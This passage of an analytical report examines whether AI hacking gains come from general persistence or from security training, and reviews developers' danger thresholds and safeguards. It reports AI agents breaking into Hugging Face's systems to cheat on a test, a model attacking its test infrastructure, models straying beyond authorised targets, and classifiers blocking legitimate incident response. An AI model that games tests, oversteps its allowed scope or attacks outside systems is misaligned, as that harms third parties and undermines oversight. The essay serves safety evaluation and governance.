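Still, neither company's training statement matches the pattern of gains very well. Anthropic credits general improvements for Mythos Preview, but the model's clearest lead was in a specialised skill. GPT-5.3-Codex made its largest security gains on long attacks, even though OpenAI had trained it on a specialised skill. OpenAI's statement also makes GPT-5.5 weaker evidence for AISI's by-product explanation. GPT-5.5 came out after OpenAI had begun direct security training and may have received it too, so its match with Mythos Preview can't show that general improvements were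 enough.

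## GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Cyber: a general model and its security-tuned version

GPT-5.3-Codex combined general progress and direct security training in one model. OpenAI's later releases make the two easier to compare, because in 2026 the company also produced security-tuned versions of its flagship models for approved defenders. GPT-5.6 Cyber and GPT-6 Cyber are the tuned versions of two successive general models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra respectively.

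Security tuning can change a model's behaviour as well as its skill. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) says the company trained GPT-5.6 Cyber to do better at specialised work, such as chaining exploits, and to refuse fewer sensitive requests. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* adds a third aim, keeping the model within the scope that researchers set.

### Four scores on ExploitGym

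All four models have scores on ExploitGym, a benchmark for building exploits. OpenAI reports the scores of the general models, which it tested without its production safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports the scores of the tuned models, which also come from OpenAI's own tests.

| Generation | General model | Security-tuned version |
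|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 30.3% | 32.1% |
| GPT-6 | 42.4% | 48.5% |

The newer generation adds 12.1 percentage points without security tuning and 16.4 with it. Tuning adds 1.8 points to the older model and 6.1 to the newer one. Averaging the two estimates for each effect, the new generation accounts for 14.25 of the 18.2 points between Sol and GPT-6 Cyber, or 78%, and tuning accounts for 3.95. The shares are almost the same when calculated in log-odds. GPT-6 Astra, the newer general model, also beats GPT-5.6 Cyber, the older security-tuned model, by about 10 points.

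If OpenAI ran each of the 898 tasks once, each score has a standard error of about 1.6 points. The 1.8-point gain from tuning the older model and the 4.3-point difference between the two tuning gains could then both be due to chance. The gain from the new generation is much too large to be due to chance. We also don't know whether both tuned models received the same training. GPT-6 Cyber may have gained more because its tuning was longer or better, rather than because Astra was a stronger model to start from.

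The result was very different for an earlier pair of models. According to VPN Central's *OpenAI Releases GPT-5.5-Cyber to Help Defenders Find and Patch Vulnerabilities Faster*, GPT-5.5 scored 25.95% on ExploitGym and its tuned version scored 39.5%. This 13.6-point gain is larger than the one from Sol to Astra. On CyberGym, where an agent only has to reproduce a flaw, tuning raised the score from 81.8% to 85.6%.

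OpenAI had moved to a new implementation of ExploitGym by August 2026, so the GPT-5.5 scores aren't comparable with the later ones. GPT-5.6 Cyber scored higher than GPT-5.5-Cyber on the new version. If GPT-5.6 Cyber's 32.1% comes from that version, GPT-5.5-Cyber must have scored below 32.1% on it, at least 7 points lower than on the old version. The new implementation would then have changed GPT-5.5-Cyber's score by more than security tuning changed the score of either later model.

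The setup may not explain the whole contrast. OpenAI could also have moved some security training from the tuned version into the general model between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, though this is a guess. Tuning would then add less, and the new generation would look more important on ExploitGym even if the total amount of security training had not changed.

### Tests that only some of the models took

Other tests give only partial comparisons. A dash marks a missing figure.

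| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Cyber | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 78.5% | below Sol | 100% | – |
| Working Linux exploits | 166 | – | – | 948 |
| Sensitive security requests completed | 1.5% | 95.0% | – | – |
| Cyber jailbreak requests refused | 59% | – | 91.5% | – |
| FrontierCyber challenges solved, of 226 | 34 | – | 86 | – |
| Zero Energy, completed runs that succeeded | none | – | 11 of 11 | – |

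The Linux result is the most striking, but it compares Sol, the older general model, with GPT-6 Cyber, the newer tuned one, so it doesn't separate the effect of the new generation from that of tuning. OpenAI used the same research harness for both, so the harness doesn't explain the difference. GPT-6 Cyber reproduced 1,724 flaws and built working exploits for 55% of them, and its total is 5.7 times Sol's. If tuning helped in the same proportion as on ExploitGym, Astra alone would have built about 830 exploits, and the new generation would account for nearly all of the increase. But tuning might help much more on Linux, especially if OpenAI trained the model on similar flaws, and we would need Astra's own count to find out.

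Tuning made the older model worse on ExploitBench. With the standard limit of 300 turns, GPT-5.6 Cyber used more tokens per solved task than Sol and scored lower, but the gap narrowed when OpenAI allowed 600 turns. It also did worse than Sol on a test of finding and reporting vulnerabilities, which OpenAI attributes to shorter and less detailed reports. It did better than Sol on a test of finding unknown flaws and judging their severity, which OpenAI attributes to the model's specialised training.

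OpenAI notes that GPT-5.6 Cyber tends to reason longer than Sol and use more tokens, so its small lead on ExploitGym may come partly from extra computation. Security tuning can evidently change how long a model works as well as its security knowledge, as it did for the open-weight models trained to repair software flaws. Jared Atkinson of the security firm SpecterOps, an early customer, says GPT-5.6 Cyber keeps track of complex state better, which is a part of persistence. He also credits it with better reasoning about exploits and fewer refusals, and he was comparing it with earlier models in general, so we can't tell from his account which change mattered.

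### Skill, permission and staying in scope

A model scores zero on any task it refuses, however skilled it is. Suppose Astra refused one ExploitGym task in eight, regardless of difficulty, and tuning only removed those refusals. Its score would rise from 42.4% to about 48.5%, which would explain GPT-6 Cyber's entire advantage. For the older pair, a refusal rate of about one in eighteen would be enough to explain the gap.

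Tuning made the older model much more willing to comply. OpenAI tested its models on requests for help with tasks such as bypassing authentication and gaining higher privileges. Sol completed 1.5% of them in its ordinary form and 2.0% after OpenAI removed its surrounding filters, so the refusals came almost entirely from the model's own training. GPT-5.6 Cyber completed 95.0%. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) emphasises this greater willingness in its title.

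Yet the same tuning raised the ExploitGym score by only 1.8 points. If Sol had refused many of the ExploitGym tasks, removing its refusals should have raised the score much more. Most likely Sol was already attempting most of them, since a benchmark that supplies a known flaw in an isolated environment looks less suspicious than a request to steal someone's browser cookies. A loss of skill could also have offset a gain from fewer refusals, and the lower ExploitBench score makes this more plausible.

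Removing refusals may account for more of the gain from security tuning in the newer pair. OpenAI trained Astra to resist attempts to get disallowed hacking help, and it refused 91.5% of such requests, compared with 59% for Sol. Switching off production safeguards for a test doesn't necessarily undo this training. If Astra also refuses more legitimate exploit tasks than Sol does, tuning had more refusals to remove, which could explain why it added 6.1 points to Astra and only 1.8 to Sol. Testing this fairly would require a version of Astra trained only to stop refusing, as in Wallace and colleagues' biology comparison.

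A model's obedience to limits can raise or lower its score. OpenAI tested whether models go beyond their authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. Without production safeguards, Sol did so 48% of the time and Astra never did. ExploitGym doesn't count attacks through flaws other than the assigned one, so an agent that uses them can lose points. Claude Mythos Preview made 69 such attacks, equal to 7.7% of the tasks and more than the gain from tuning Astra, so a model could noticeably improve its score just by keeping to the assigned flaw. In a real attack, though, an intruder who takes any available route has an advantage over one who respects limits.

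### Larger gains on long scenarios

Irregular tested the two general models, Sol and Astra, so its results reflect the new generation, not the security tuning. On CyScenarioBench, which tests long, multi-stage attacks, the average success rate rose from 27% for Sol to 59% for Astra. On the firm's short, well-defined tasks, the rate rose from 94% to 100% for simulated network attacks and from 85% to 100% for finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

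Better persistence would explain why Astra improved more on longer tasks. But Sol had little room to improve on most of the short tasks, so the small gains there are weak evidence of how much Astra's skill grew. The short tasks on evading detection are more informative because they left plenty of room to improve, yet Sol scored 51% and Astra 52%. Whatever made Astra so much better at long attacks did not measurably improve its evasion. Evasion probably depends on specific knowledge of how defenders detect intruders, and Astra may not have gained much of it.

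Results on FrontierCyber, Irregular's test on real software and hardware, complicate this picture. Irregular plants no flaws in the targets, and some challenges require the model to discover a previously unknown one. Astra improved most on the challenges that Irregular had predicted would be easy, from 14% to 63%, and less on the medium ones (15% to 30%) and hard ones (17% to 39%). Neither model solved any in the top category. If the predicted difficulty reflects the length of the work, we would not expect this pattern from persistence alone. However, the predictions were not very accurate, since both models did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones.

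Astra's successful FrontierCyber runs were also substantially cheaper at equal prices per token. Greater hacking skill would reduce wasted tokens, but at least part of the saving probably has a general cause, because Astra also became more efficient outside security. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of ordinary computer use, OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task, while Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes.

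### The Zero Energy range

The two generations differed most on AISI's Zero Energy range. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the range. SpecterOps helped build the network, which follows many recommended defensive practices, and the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

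GPT-6.2 Astra, a general model that followed GPT-6 Astra, solved the range in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that finished. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth run. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt.

The test conditions favoured the attacker. The AI Security Institute (AISI) disabled the models' cyber safeguards, according to its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), so the results don't show what a member of the public could do with them. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a foothold. The error made the task easier for the successful models than AISI had intended, but it can't explain why Sol failed if Sol had the same foothold.

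The lack of defenders matters particularly for GPT-6 Astra because its median solution took 42.6 hours, which would have given a real security team nearly two days to notice the attack. The median for GPT-6.2 Astra was 15.4 hours, and its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes. Median costs were $429 for GPT-6 Astra and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

Both Astra models succeeded so often on the range that the results can't show which is more reliable. Eleven successes in 11 runs are consistent with a true success rate as low as about 72%. The difference in speed is clearer. GPT-6 Astra took almost three times as long as GPT-6.2 Astra but was persistent enough to succeed in every completed run, so GPT-6.2 Astra mainly improved efficiency. That improvement could come from better hacking technique or from fewer wasted steps.

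Sol's failure on Zero Energy is harder to attribute to a lack of persistence, because OpenAI reports that Sol completed AISI's earlier range, The Last Ones, in 7 of 10 attempts. Sol could therefore sustain a long attack when someone had built a route for it to find, but the models that succeeded on Zero Energy had to work out a route themselves. AISI observed them forming hypotheses, running experiments, and building or repairing tools, which it had not seen in its ranges before.

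This behaviour combines domain skill with general ability, because building a missing attack tool takes knowledge of the attack as well as coding skill and the patience to test the result. Zero Energy is also a harder range than The Last Ones, so it may have required more sustained work than Sol could manage. A count of successes can't distinguish between these explanations. A record of where each Sol run stalled would help, as would a rerun in which Sol had the tools that the Astra models built. If Sol then succeeded, missing technique would be the more likely obstacle, although ready-made tools would also shorten the attack.

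### What a new generation contains

A new generation of model combines several changes, though the comparison so far treats them as one. OpenAI describes Astra as the product of "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment". OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the training in general terms, as diverse data followed by reinforcement learning that teaches the model to reason, try different strategies and recognise its mistakes. Its training section gives neither the amount of computing power nor a breakdown of the training tasks.

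Each part of the bundle could raise hacking scores in a different way. More computing power in pretraining usually gives a model more knowledge of every field, including security. Long-horizon agentic training improves persistence. OpenAI may also have given Astra more security training than Sol, for example by reusing the tasks it developed for GPT-5.6 Cyber. In that case, some of the 12.1 points credited to the new generation on ExploitGym would come from domain training.

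Astra improved broadly, which is evidence that much of the gain was general. Besides its results in computer use, it scored 98% on the hardest tier of the mathematics test FrontierMath, which extra security training wouldn't explain. But Astra may also have had extra security training, and the scores alone can't show how much.

OpenAI could separate these causes without releasing its models or training data. The most useful figures would be the shares of Astra's and Sol's reinforcement learning devoted to security tasks, along with the typical length of the other tasks. Scores at several equal token budgets would show whether Astra does better with the same number of tokens or mostly benefits from using more. OpenAI already reported GPT-5.6's results in a similar way, as curves across levels of reasoning effort instead of single scores. Refusal rates for each test would show whether a model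 scored low because it refused tasks or because it couldn't do them.

An ablation would be stronger evidence than any of these figures. OpenAI could repeat the last stage of Astra's training with the security tasks replaced by equally long tasks from other fields, then run ExploitGym again. If that version scored 40%, security tasks in that stage would account for only 2.4 of the 12.1 points. If it scored 32%, they would account for 10.4, and most of what looks like general progress would come from domain training. A cheaper experiment would be to apply GPT-5.6 Cyber's tuning, unchanged, to Astra. This would at least show whether the same security training does more for a stronger model.

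## Which test results should trigger a danger threshold

Developers have had to set danger thresholds without knowing how much of the rise in hacking scores comes from persistence. Their policies require them to examine a model more closely after some test results and to strengthen its safeguards after others. If the result is a false alarm, the extra testing wastes money and staff time, while the extra safeguards can interrupt legitimate work for everyone who uses the model.

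### Company thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two danger levels for hacking. A model is High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened (specially protected) real-world systems without human intervention, or if it can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. High models need safeguards before release, and Critical models need them during development too. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on these definitions, calls the High level vague and the Critical level extremely high. It raises the concern that AI could greatly help human hackers before it automates their work.

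OpenAI tests every frontier model it plans to release. Its framework also covers internal agents that substantially extend what AI can do, major changes in how people can use an existing model, and minor updates that unexpectedly make a model more capable. The rule on minor updates is hard to apply because OpenAI has to test an update to find out whether it made the model more capable.

The framework sets no token budget for tests. Testers should use the most capable settings, the best available scaffold and a version of the model that rarely refuses. OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do. Persistence has no threshold of its own. OpenAI lists "long-range autonomy", the ability to carry out a long sequence of actions such as a whole cyberattack without human direction, as a research topic. Long-range autonomy affects safeguards only once a model is rated High or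 Critical in a dangerous field.

Google gives general ability a larger role. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, a model reaches Google's cyber threshold if it gives enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm at severe scale. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets a lower "alert threshold" to flag models that might reach the danger level before the next full assessment. Google makes a full assessment before it first releases a new frontier model. After a later round of post-training (the training that follows pretraining), it checks whether the model has improved materially, partly by using general benchmarks. It repeats the full assessment only if the improvement could undermine the case that the risks are acceptable. Google also sets no fixed budget and promises only "appropriate" scaffolding and computing power.

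The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) appears to have no separate threshold for hacking. Its thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold, so it fixes no test or budget in advance. Instead, it relies on Risk Reports, which assess its models' abilities and safeguards at the time of publication.

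Anthropic's threshold for automated research includes a general trigger, which is a doubling in the speed of AI progress that is plausibly due to AI doing the research. Whether progress has doubled depends heavily on the earlier period used for comparison, and the speed-up Anthropic measured for Claude Mythos Preview counts as a doubling only for some choices of that period. Even a doubling would not have met the threshold, because Anthropic credited the gains it could identify to human researchers.

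The Frontier Model Forum finds that most companies' thresholds are variations on two ideas: AI giving significant help to people with little expertise, and AI carrying out attacks from start to finish. It suggests using training compute to decide which models to examine, then comparing each with a reference model to see whether its general ability has changed in ways relevant to the danger. It advises against relying on any single test and notes that developers' results are hard to compare because there is no standard way of eliciting a model's full ability.

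### Government triggers

OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with Californian law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires companies to have a safety framework. The document repeats the High and Critical definitions from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* as Tiers 2 and 3, but it refers to persistence more explicitly. Its examples of Tier 3 include adapting to hardened defences and sustaining a whole operation without human intervention.

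Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that updates are required when a model's capabilities change materially or new integrations raise the risk. The rule on integrations could cover a new tool or scaffold even if the model stays the same. A threshold based on training compute would miss such a change.

An order in June gave US federal agencies until 1 August 2026 to establish a classified process for testing frontier models. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* describes the deadline and the shortage of suitable tests. Secrecy makes it harder for developers to train models on the test tasks, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the government gives agents enough time and tokens to show what they can do.

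### How OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical

OpenAI had expected its models to cross these thresholds. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that the score of OpenAI's models on a capture-the-flag test rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November. OpenAI linked its models' growing hacking skill to their ability to work autonomously for longer, and said it would plan as though each new model could reach the High threshold. In February 2026 it released the first model it treated as High.

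OpenAI warned about Astra on 7 August 2026. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that tests over the past few days had shown significant advances in both agentic coding and security, and that the company could not rule out the Critical level. OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September and released the model two days later. Because it acted before it was certain, it had more than three weeks to strengthen protections. The announcement doesn't show whether the coding results or the security results alone would have prompted the warning.

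Older hacking tests were of little use for the decision. OpenAI retired the capture-the-flag and web-application tests it had used to identify High models, because recent models scored too close to the maximum. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench even at its lowest reasoning effort, but memory may have inflated this result. In one task, it failed to exploit the assigned flaw and instead used a different published flaw it remembered.

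OpenAI therefore built a similar test from 20 serious flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra succeeded much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and used far fewer tokens. It also found and exploited two flaws that nobody had reported. In another new test, models try to break the kind of software used to contain AI agents. Astra succeeded on 10 of 22 targets and Sol on one.

The most direct evidence came from long runs against real software. Astra could direct up to 64 subagents, or further agents working on parts of the task. Experts supervised for safety but could not suggest ideas. Astra took 29 hours to break into a browser build that turned out to lack some standard protections, and 12 more to adapt the attack to the official release. It also gained full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours. These runs tested persistence and domain skill together,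 and a test that stopped after a few hours would have missed the browser result.

The evidence is weaker for the word "many" in the definition of Critical. OpenAI's long runs covered one browser and one operating system. Irregular tested Astra on a wider range of real software and hardware and found no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The two sets of tests may have used different budgets or definitions of "hardened", and the Frontier Model Forum notes that companies have not agreed on what "well-protected" means. Astra's success on AISI's Zero Energy range in December was better evidence that it can devise an attack from a high-level goal, though no security team defended that network.

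The rating had drawbacks for legitimate users. OpenAI warned that the new safeguards might wrongly slow or stop harmless work, including long-running agent tasks unrelated to security. Users of ChatGPT and Codex might have to review a flagged action, while tasks run through the API would stop when an action was flagged. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI expected the limits to prevent some defensive work by agencies and businesses.

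### A stronger checkpoint without a release

Release dates are convenient triggers, but a model can improve between them. Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. When AISI tested a newer checkpoint (a later saved version of the same model), that number rose to 6. AISI concluded that notable jumps in ability do not always require a new release.

The rise from three to six is weak evidence by itself. If the two versions were equally good, nine successes in 20 attempts would split at least this unevenly about 37% of the time. The newer checkpoint's success on Cooling Tower makes it more likely that the improvement is real, since no model had completed that range before.

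A rule that covered only new releases would have missed this checkpoint. Google's check after post-training might have caught it if the improvement also appeared in general benchmark scores. If the newer version had mainly gained hacking skill, those scores might have barely changed. AISI doesn't say how the two versions differed, so this case doesn't show which ability a better trigger should measure. Running a few hacking tasks on every major checkpoint would cover both possibilities.

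### Thresholds based on help to novices

Some thresholds depend on how much a model helps a person with little expertise. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial of this that the research organisation RAND ran for AISI from September 2025 to January 2026. Half of the 157 participants had access to AI models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and all of them attempted cyberattacks that linked several steps.

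On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for people with technical backgrounds, but its effects on completing whole attacks were generally not statistically significant. Novices gained most on the first questions. Aguirre and colleagues interpret this as AI helping them get started, through basic skills, motivation or both. Refusals may have reduced the benefit. Half of the participants with AI were refused at least once, and 40% of those had to follow up three or more times.

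The agents that Sperisen and colleagues later tested on the same challenges solved each one in under an hour, whereas the human participants had eight hours. Running the agents on the whole set cost less than $20. The prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and people intervened only minimally, to deal with stalled processes. In one case, a model saved time by using access that another model had left behind.

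A threshold based on the human trial would have given false reassurance. RAND published the trial at the end of May 2026, but publicly available agents could already solve the challenges in April. Trials with people take months, and this one tested chatbots that give advice rather than agents that do the work.

A trial could instead let novices use agents. If a novice only has to type a simple request, the trial mostly measures what the agent can do alone. The thresholds for helping novices and for autonomous attacks would then be nearly the same, at least on undefended systems like these. A separate human trial would still be useful for attacks that depend on a person's judgement, access or ability to deceive others.

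### Whether tests predicted the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to try to cheat on it. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) argues that this ability was not surprising. It cites ExploitBench, ExploitGym, AISI's ranges and two of Irregular's benchmarks, which together had shown that leading models could find unknown flaws, build exploits and take over realistic networks. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.6 Sol had also scored far above the earlier trend on Epoch AI's combined security score.

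The argument is convincing about ability, but Epoch AI made it the day after OpenAI disclosed the incident. Epoch AI also acknowledges that the exact details would have been hard to predict. The benchmarks measured whether models could carry out an attack when asked, not whether they would attack an outside company unprompted. There had been some warning of unprompted attacks too, because AISI had described a model that was given an impossible task by mistake and tried to get into the test's own infrastructure.

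OpenAI had already rated Sol as High, but its thresholds did not prevent the break-in. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release. The models were running without the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products. A trigger tied to release would not have applied to the prototype, however well the tests predicted its abilities.

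The agents' behaviour also included warning signs. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Anthropic and Meta have since said that their own models hacked real systems during pre-release testing. Because a hacking test can itself be dangerous, capability thresholds need to apply before the most demanding tests begin.

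### Which trigger warns first

The best early warning depends on why models are getting better at hacking. The table compares triggers based on hacking scores, general agent ability, and changes in how a developer trains or runs a model.

| Trigger | If domain skill drives the rise | If persistence drives the rise | Likely false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| High score on hacking tests | Early, if the tests are hard and new | Late, unless the runs are long | Models that remember published flaws |
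| Jump in general agent ability | Late, and may miss security-tuned models | Earliest for a new model | Better agents that hack no better |
| Change in training, scaffold or budget | Earliest, if the new training covers security | Early, if agents can work for longer | Most routine updates |

Hacking scores measure the danger most directly of these results, so they are the best basis for imposing burdensome safeguards. But hacking tests become outdated quickly. The capture-the-flag test on which OpenAI's models scored 27% in August 2025 was too easy to be useful about a year later.

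General agent ability is easier to monitor than domain skill, because developers can run harmless software tasks on every checkpoint. A developer that repeated its full hacking tests whenever its models' software time horizon doubled would run them about three times a year, given AISI's estimate of one doubling every 4.2 months. Claude Opus 4.7 programmed better than Opus 4.6 but solved fewer ExploitGym tasks, which suggests that some of these repeated tests would find no gain in hacking skill.

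Such false alarms are acceptable if they lead only to more testing. Twelve runs of GPT-6 Astra on Zero Energy would cost about $5,000 at the median price, although AISI needed five months to build the range. Automatically imposing Critical-level safeguards after every jump in general ability would be far more disruptive, because it would restrict ordinary users of nearly every new flagship model.

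A general trigger can also miss a dangerous model. Security tuning raised GPT-5.5's ExploitGym score by 13.6 percentage points, and a developer watching only general benchmarks might not have noticed. But a developer knows it has added security training before it sees any score, so adding that training can itself prompt a test. This would also produce false alarms. OpenAI had gpt-oss practice hacking, for example, and saw no clear improvement.

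If persistence and domain skill multiply each other's effect, as in the invented table of success rates, the same general improvement is more worrying in a model that already knows a lot about hacking. A developer could therefore retest a model after a smaller jump in general ability if it is close to its hacking threshold.

### How far below the danger level to set an alert

An alert has to go off early enough to allow for progress before the next test. Suppose, for illustration, that a hacking time horizon of 40 hours marks the danger level and a developer tests every six months. AISI's estimate that horizons double every 4.7 months implies growth by a factor of 2^(6/4.7), or about 2.4, between tests, so the alert should be set at about 17 hours.

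That doesn't allow for a model that beats the trend. Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of Epoch's trend in security scores. If another model made a similar jump, the horizon could grow by a factor of 2^(13/4.7), or about 6.8, and the alert would have to be set at about six hours.

The alert level has to be even lower if the test uses a small token budget. One model AISI tested had a horizon about six times shorter with 2.5 million tokens than with 50 million. If that ratio held, the alert level on the low-budget test would have to be about one hour. AISI estimates that the best models of mid-2026 had already reached about two hours on that budget. A developer testing with so few tokens would have to either accept an alert that was always triggered or raise the level and risk getting no warning. Testing more often and with more tokens allows a higher alert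 level, which means fewer false alarms.

A company's own tests also can't detect changes that other people make after release. A co-founder of the security firm Armadin told Axios that the firm's agents had surpassed every public hacking benchmark within four weeks, through additional training and human expertise. OpenAI and Google say they try to allow for stronger scaffolds and other improvements, but neither framework specifies how large that allowance should be. If each company published the largest budget and strongest scaffold it had tested, outsiders could at least recognise when someone had gone beyond them.

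## Which safeguards fit a general ability and which fit a domain skill

Once a model crosses a danger threshold, its developer has to decide what to restrict: what the model learns, which requests it answers, who may use it, or how long it may work without review. The best choice depends partly on whether the danger comes from domain skill or persistence. All of these restrictions hinder some legitimate work.

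### Leaving security out of training

A developer can filter security material out of the training data or leave out practice on security tasks. Both choices assume that a lack of domain skill is what limits the model, and that a model with strong general ability can't quickly look up or work out what it never learned. In biology, experiments with filtered models support this for stored facts. It is more doubtful in security, which overlaps with ordinary programming. The Frontier Model Forum describes methods for removing dangerous abilities as largely experimental, and says companies don't widely use them against hacking.

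Anthropic has tried the milder option of not training a model on the domain skill. It says in *Introducing Claude Opus 5* that it intentionally avoided training Opus 5 and its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on security tasks. Opus 5 still improved substantially at them, which Anthropic attributes to general progress. In a test on open-source software, Opus 5 found flaws 79.4% of the time, compared with 80% for Claude Mythos 5, according to Quartz (2026). But it built working exploits on only 4 challenges, while Mythos 5 did so on 13.

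The result suggests that general training is enough to make a model good at finding flaws, but not at exploiting them. Opus 5 led every other model on some coding tests, so low general ability is unlikely to explain its weakness at exploits. The two models had only 17 successes between them, though. If they were equally good and had the same number of tries, a split at least this uneven would happen about 5% of the time.

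It is also unclear whether the missing security practice caused the gap. Anthropic said it had not explicitly trained the earlier Mythos Preview to build exploits either. If the same is true of Mythos 5, the gap must have another cause, such as knowledge from pretraining.

Any gap may also close quickly. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that on CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of long attacks, Opus 5.5 scored 67.6% without safeguards, while Mythos 5.1, which only vetted organisations could use, scored 61.7%. If Anthropic also kept security tasks out of Opus 5.5's training, general progress was enough to overtake the restricted model.

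Anthropic's earlier attempt to reduce Opus 4.7's hacking ability may have kept that skill from improving for one model generation. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, thezvi concludes from the system card that the model was about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6.

Removing knowledge from a model deprives every user of it, including ordinary programmers. To give the knowledge back to a trusted customer, a developer has to keep a second version of the model or a removable part that contains it.

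### Blocking requests by type

A classifier is an AI system that checks requests to a model and the model's replies, or its internal activity, for signs of misuse. It blocks some uses of the model's ability but leaves the ability intact. Most security work is dual use (it can help both attackers and defenders), so the developer has to decide which types of request to block.

According to hugobowne's summary of the system card in *Section 3*, Anthropic began with three categories of use for Mythos Preview. Prohibited uses, such as developing a computer worm, have almost no harmless purpose. High-risk dual uses, such as building exploits, have some legitimate purposes but could cause serious harm. Dual uses, such as a programmer looking for flaws, are often legitimate. Anthropic monitored these uses without blocking them because only vetted defenders had the model.

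For Claude Fable 5, which anyone can use, Anthropic replaced the last category with two, low-risk dual use and benign use.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | ransomware, removing stolen data, hiding from security software | block |
| High-risk dual use | exploit development, penetration testing, moving between machines | block until Anthropic can better limit access to legitimate users |
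| Low-risk dual use | scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can find | allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Benign | debugging, patching, analysing logs | allow |

A penetration test is an authorised attack that checks an organisation's defences.

Classifiers work only if dangerous requests look different from harmless ones, but they can work regardless of how the model became capable. An agent that learned persistence from office work still has to steal passwords and run exploits to complete most attacks, and a classifier can block those steps. Classifiers therefore suit a general ability better than filtering does, as long as the attack contains recognisable hacking.

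Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that the AI companies' models that reached real systems during security tests in the summer of 2026 mostly did so by basic means, such as reusing exposed login details. Logging in with a password looks like routine administration. A persistent agent could try thousands of such steps, and a classifier that examined each one separately might find nothing to block.

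Anthropic's standard for finding flaws also depends on what competitors offer. The company aims to stop Fable 5 from finding flaws that other widely available models can't find. As those models improve, fewer flaws are worth blocking, even if Fable 5 stays the same.

How much safeguards hinder legitimate users depends on how cautious the developer is. Anthropic deliberately gave Fable 5 a wide "safety margin", so a request has to look clearly safe to get through. Opus 5 has looser classifiers, which allow it to search source code for flaws but block penetration testing and exploit generation. Anthropic expects them to intervene about 85% less often than Fable 5's. Opus 5's weaker exploit skill probably makes the looser classifiers less risky, so leaving out domain training may allow a developer to block fewer requests.

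By contrast, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model. The public version differs from the one for vetted users only in its safeguards.

A classifier can also block the people responding to an attack. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that after the July break-in, the company wanted AI agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. The log contained real attack commands, and the commercial models it first tried blocked the requests. Hugging Face instead ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own computers and finished in hours what would usually take days. Anthropic lists log analysis as a benign use, but the text of an attack looks much the same to a classifier whether someone is carrying out the attack or investigating it. A safeguard based on an agent's actions could have told the two apart, because the investigators' agents had no need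 to run the commands against a target.

### Limiting access to vetted users

Anthropic says that whether high-risk work is legitimate or harmful depends on who does it and under what authority. Vetting is meant to establish both. Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for securing important software, gave about 50 organisations access to Mythos Preview in April 2026. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more organisations in June. In October, its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) introduced three levels of access for security professionals.

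OpenAI's Daybreak programme has two levels. Blue relaxes the safeguards on some general models for defensive work, and Red adds models trained for security. OpenAI checks applicants' identities, monitors their use and requires legal declarations. Approved users may test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test.

Vetting suits dangerous abilities that most customers can do without. It is reasonable for a security-tuned model such as GPT-6 Cyber, for which OpenAI requires separate approval even within Red. It suits persistence poorly, because customers in every field want agents that can finish long tasks. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore offer their general models widely and vet people who want to use them for sensitive security work. This arrangement still needs classifiers that detect such work or models that recognise and refuse it.

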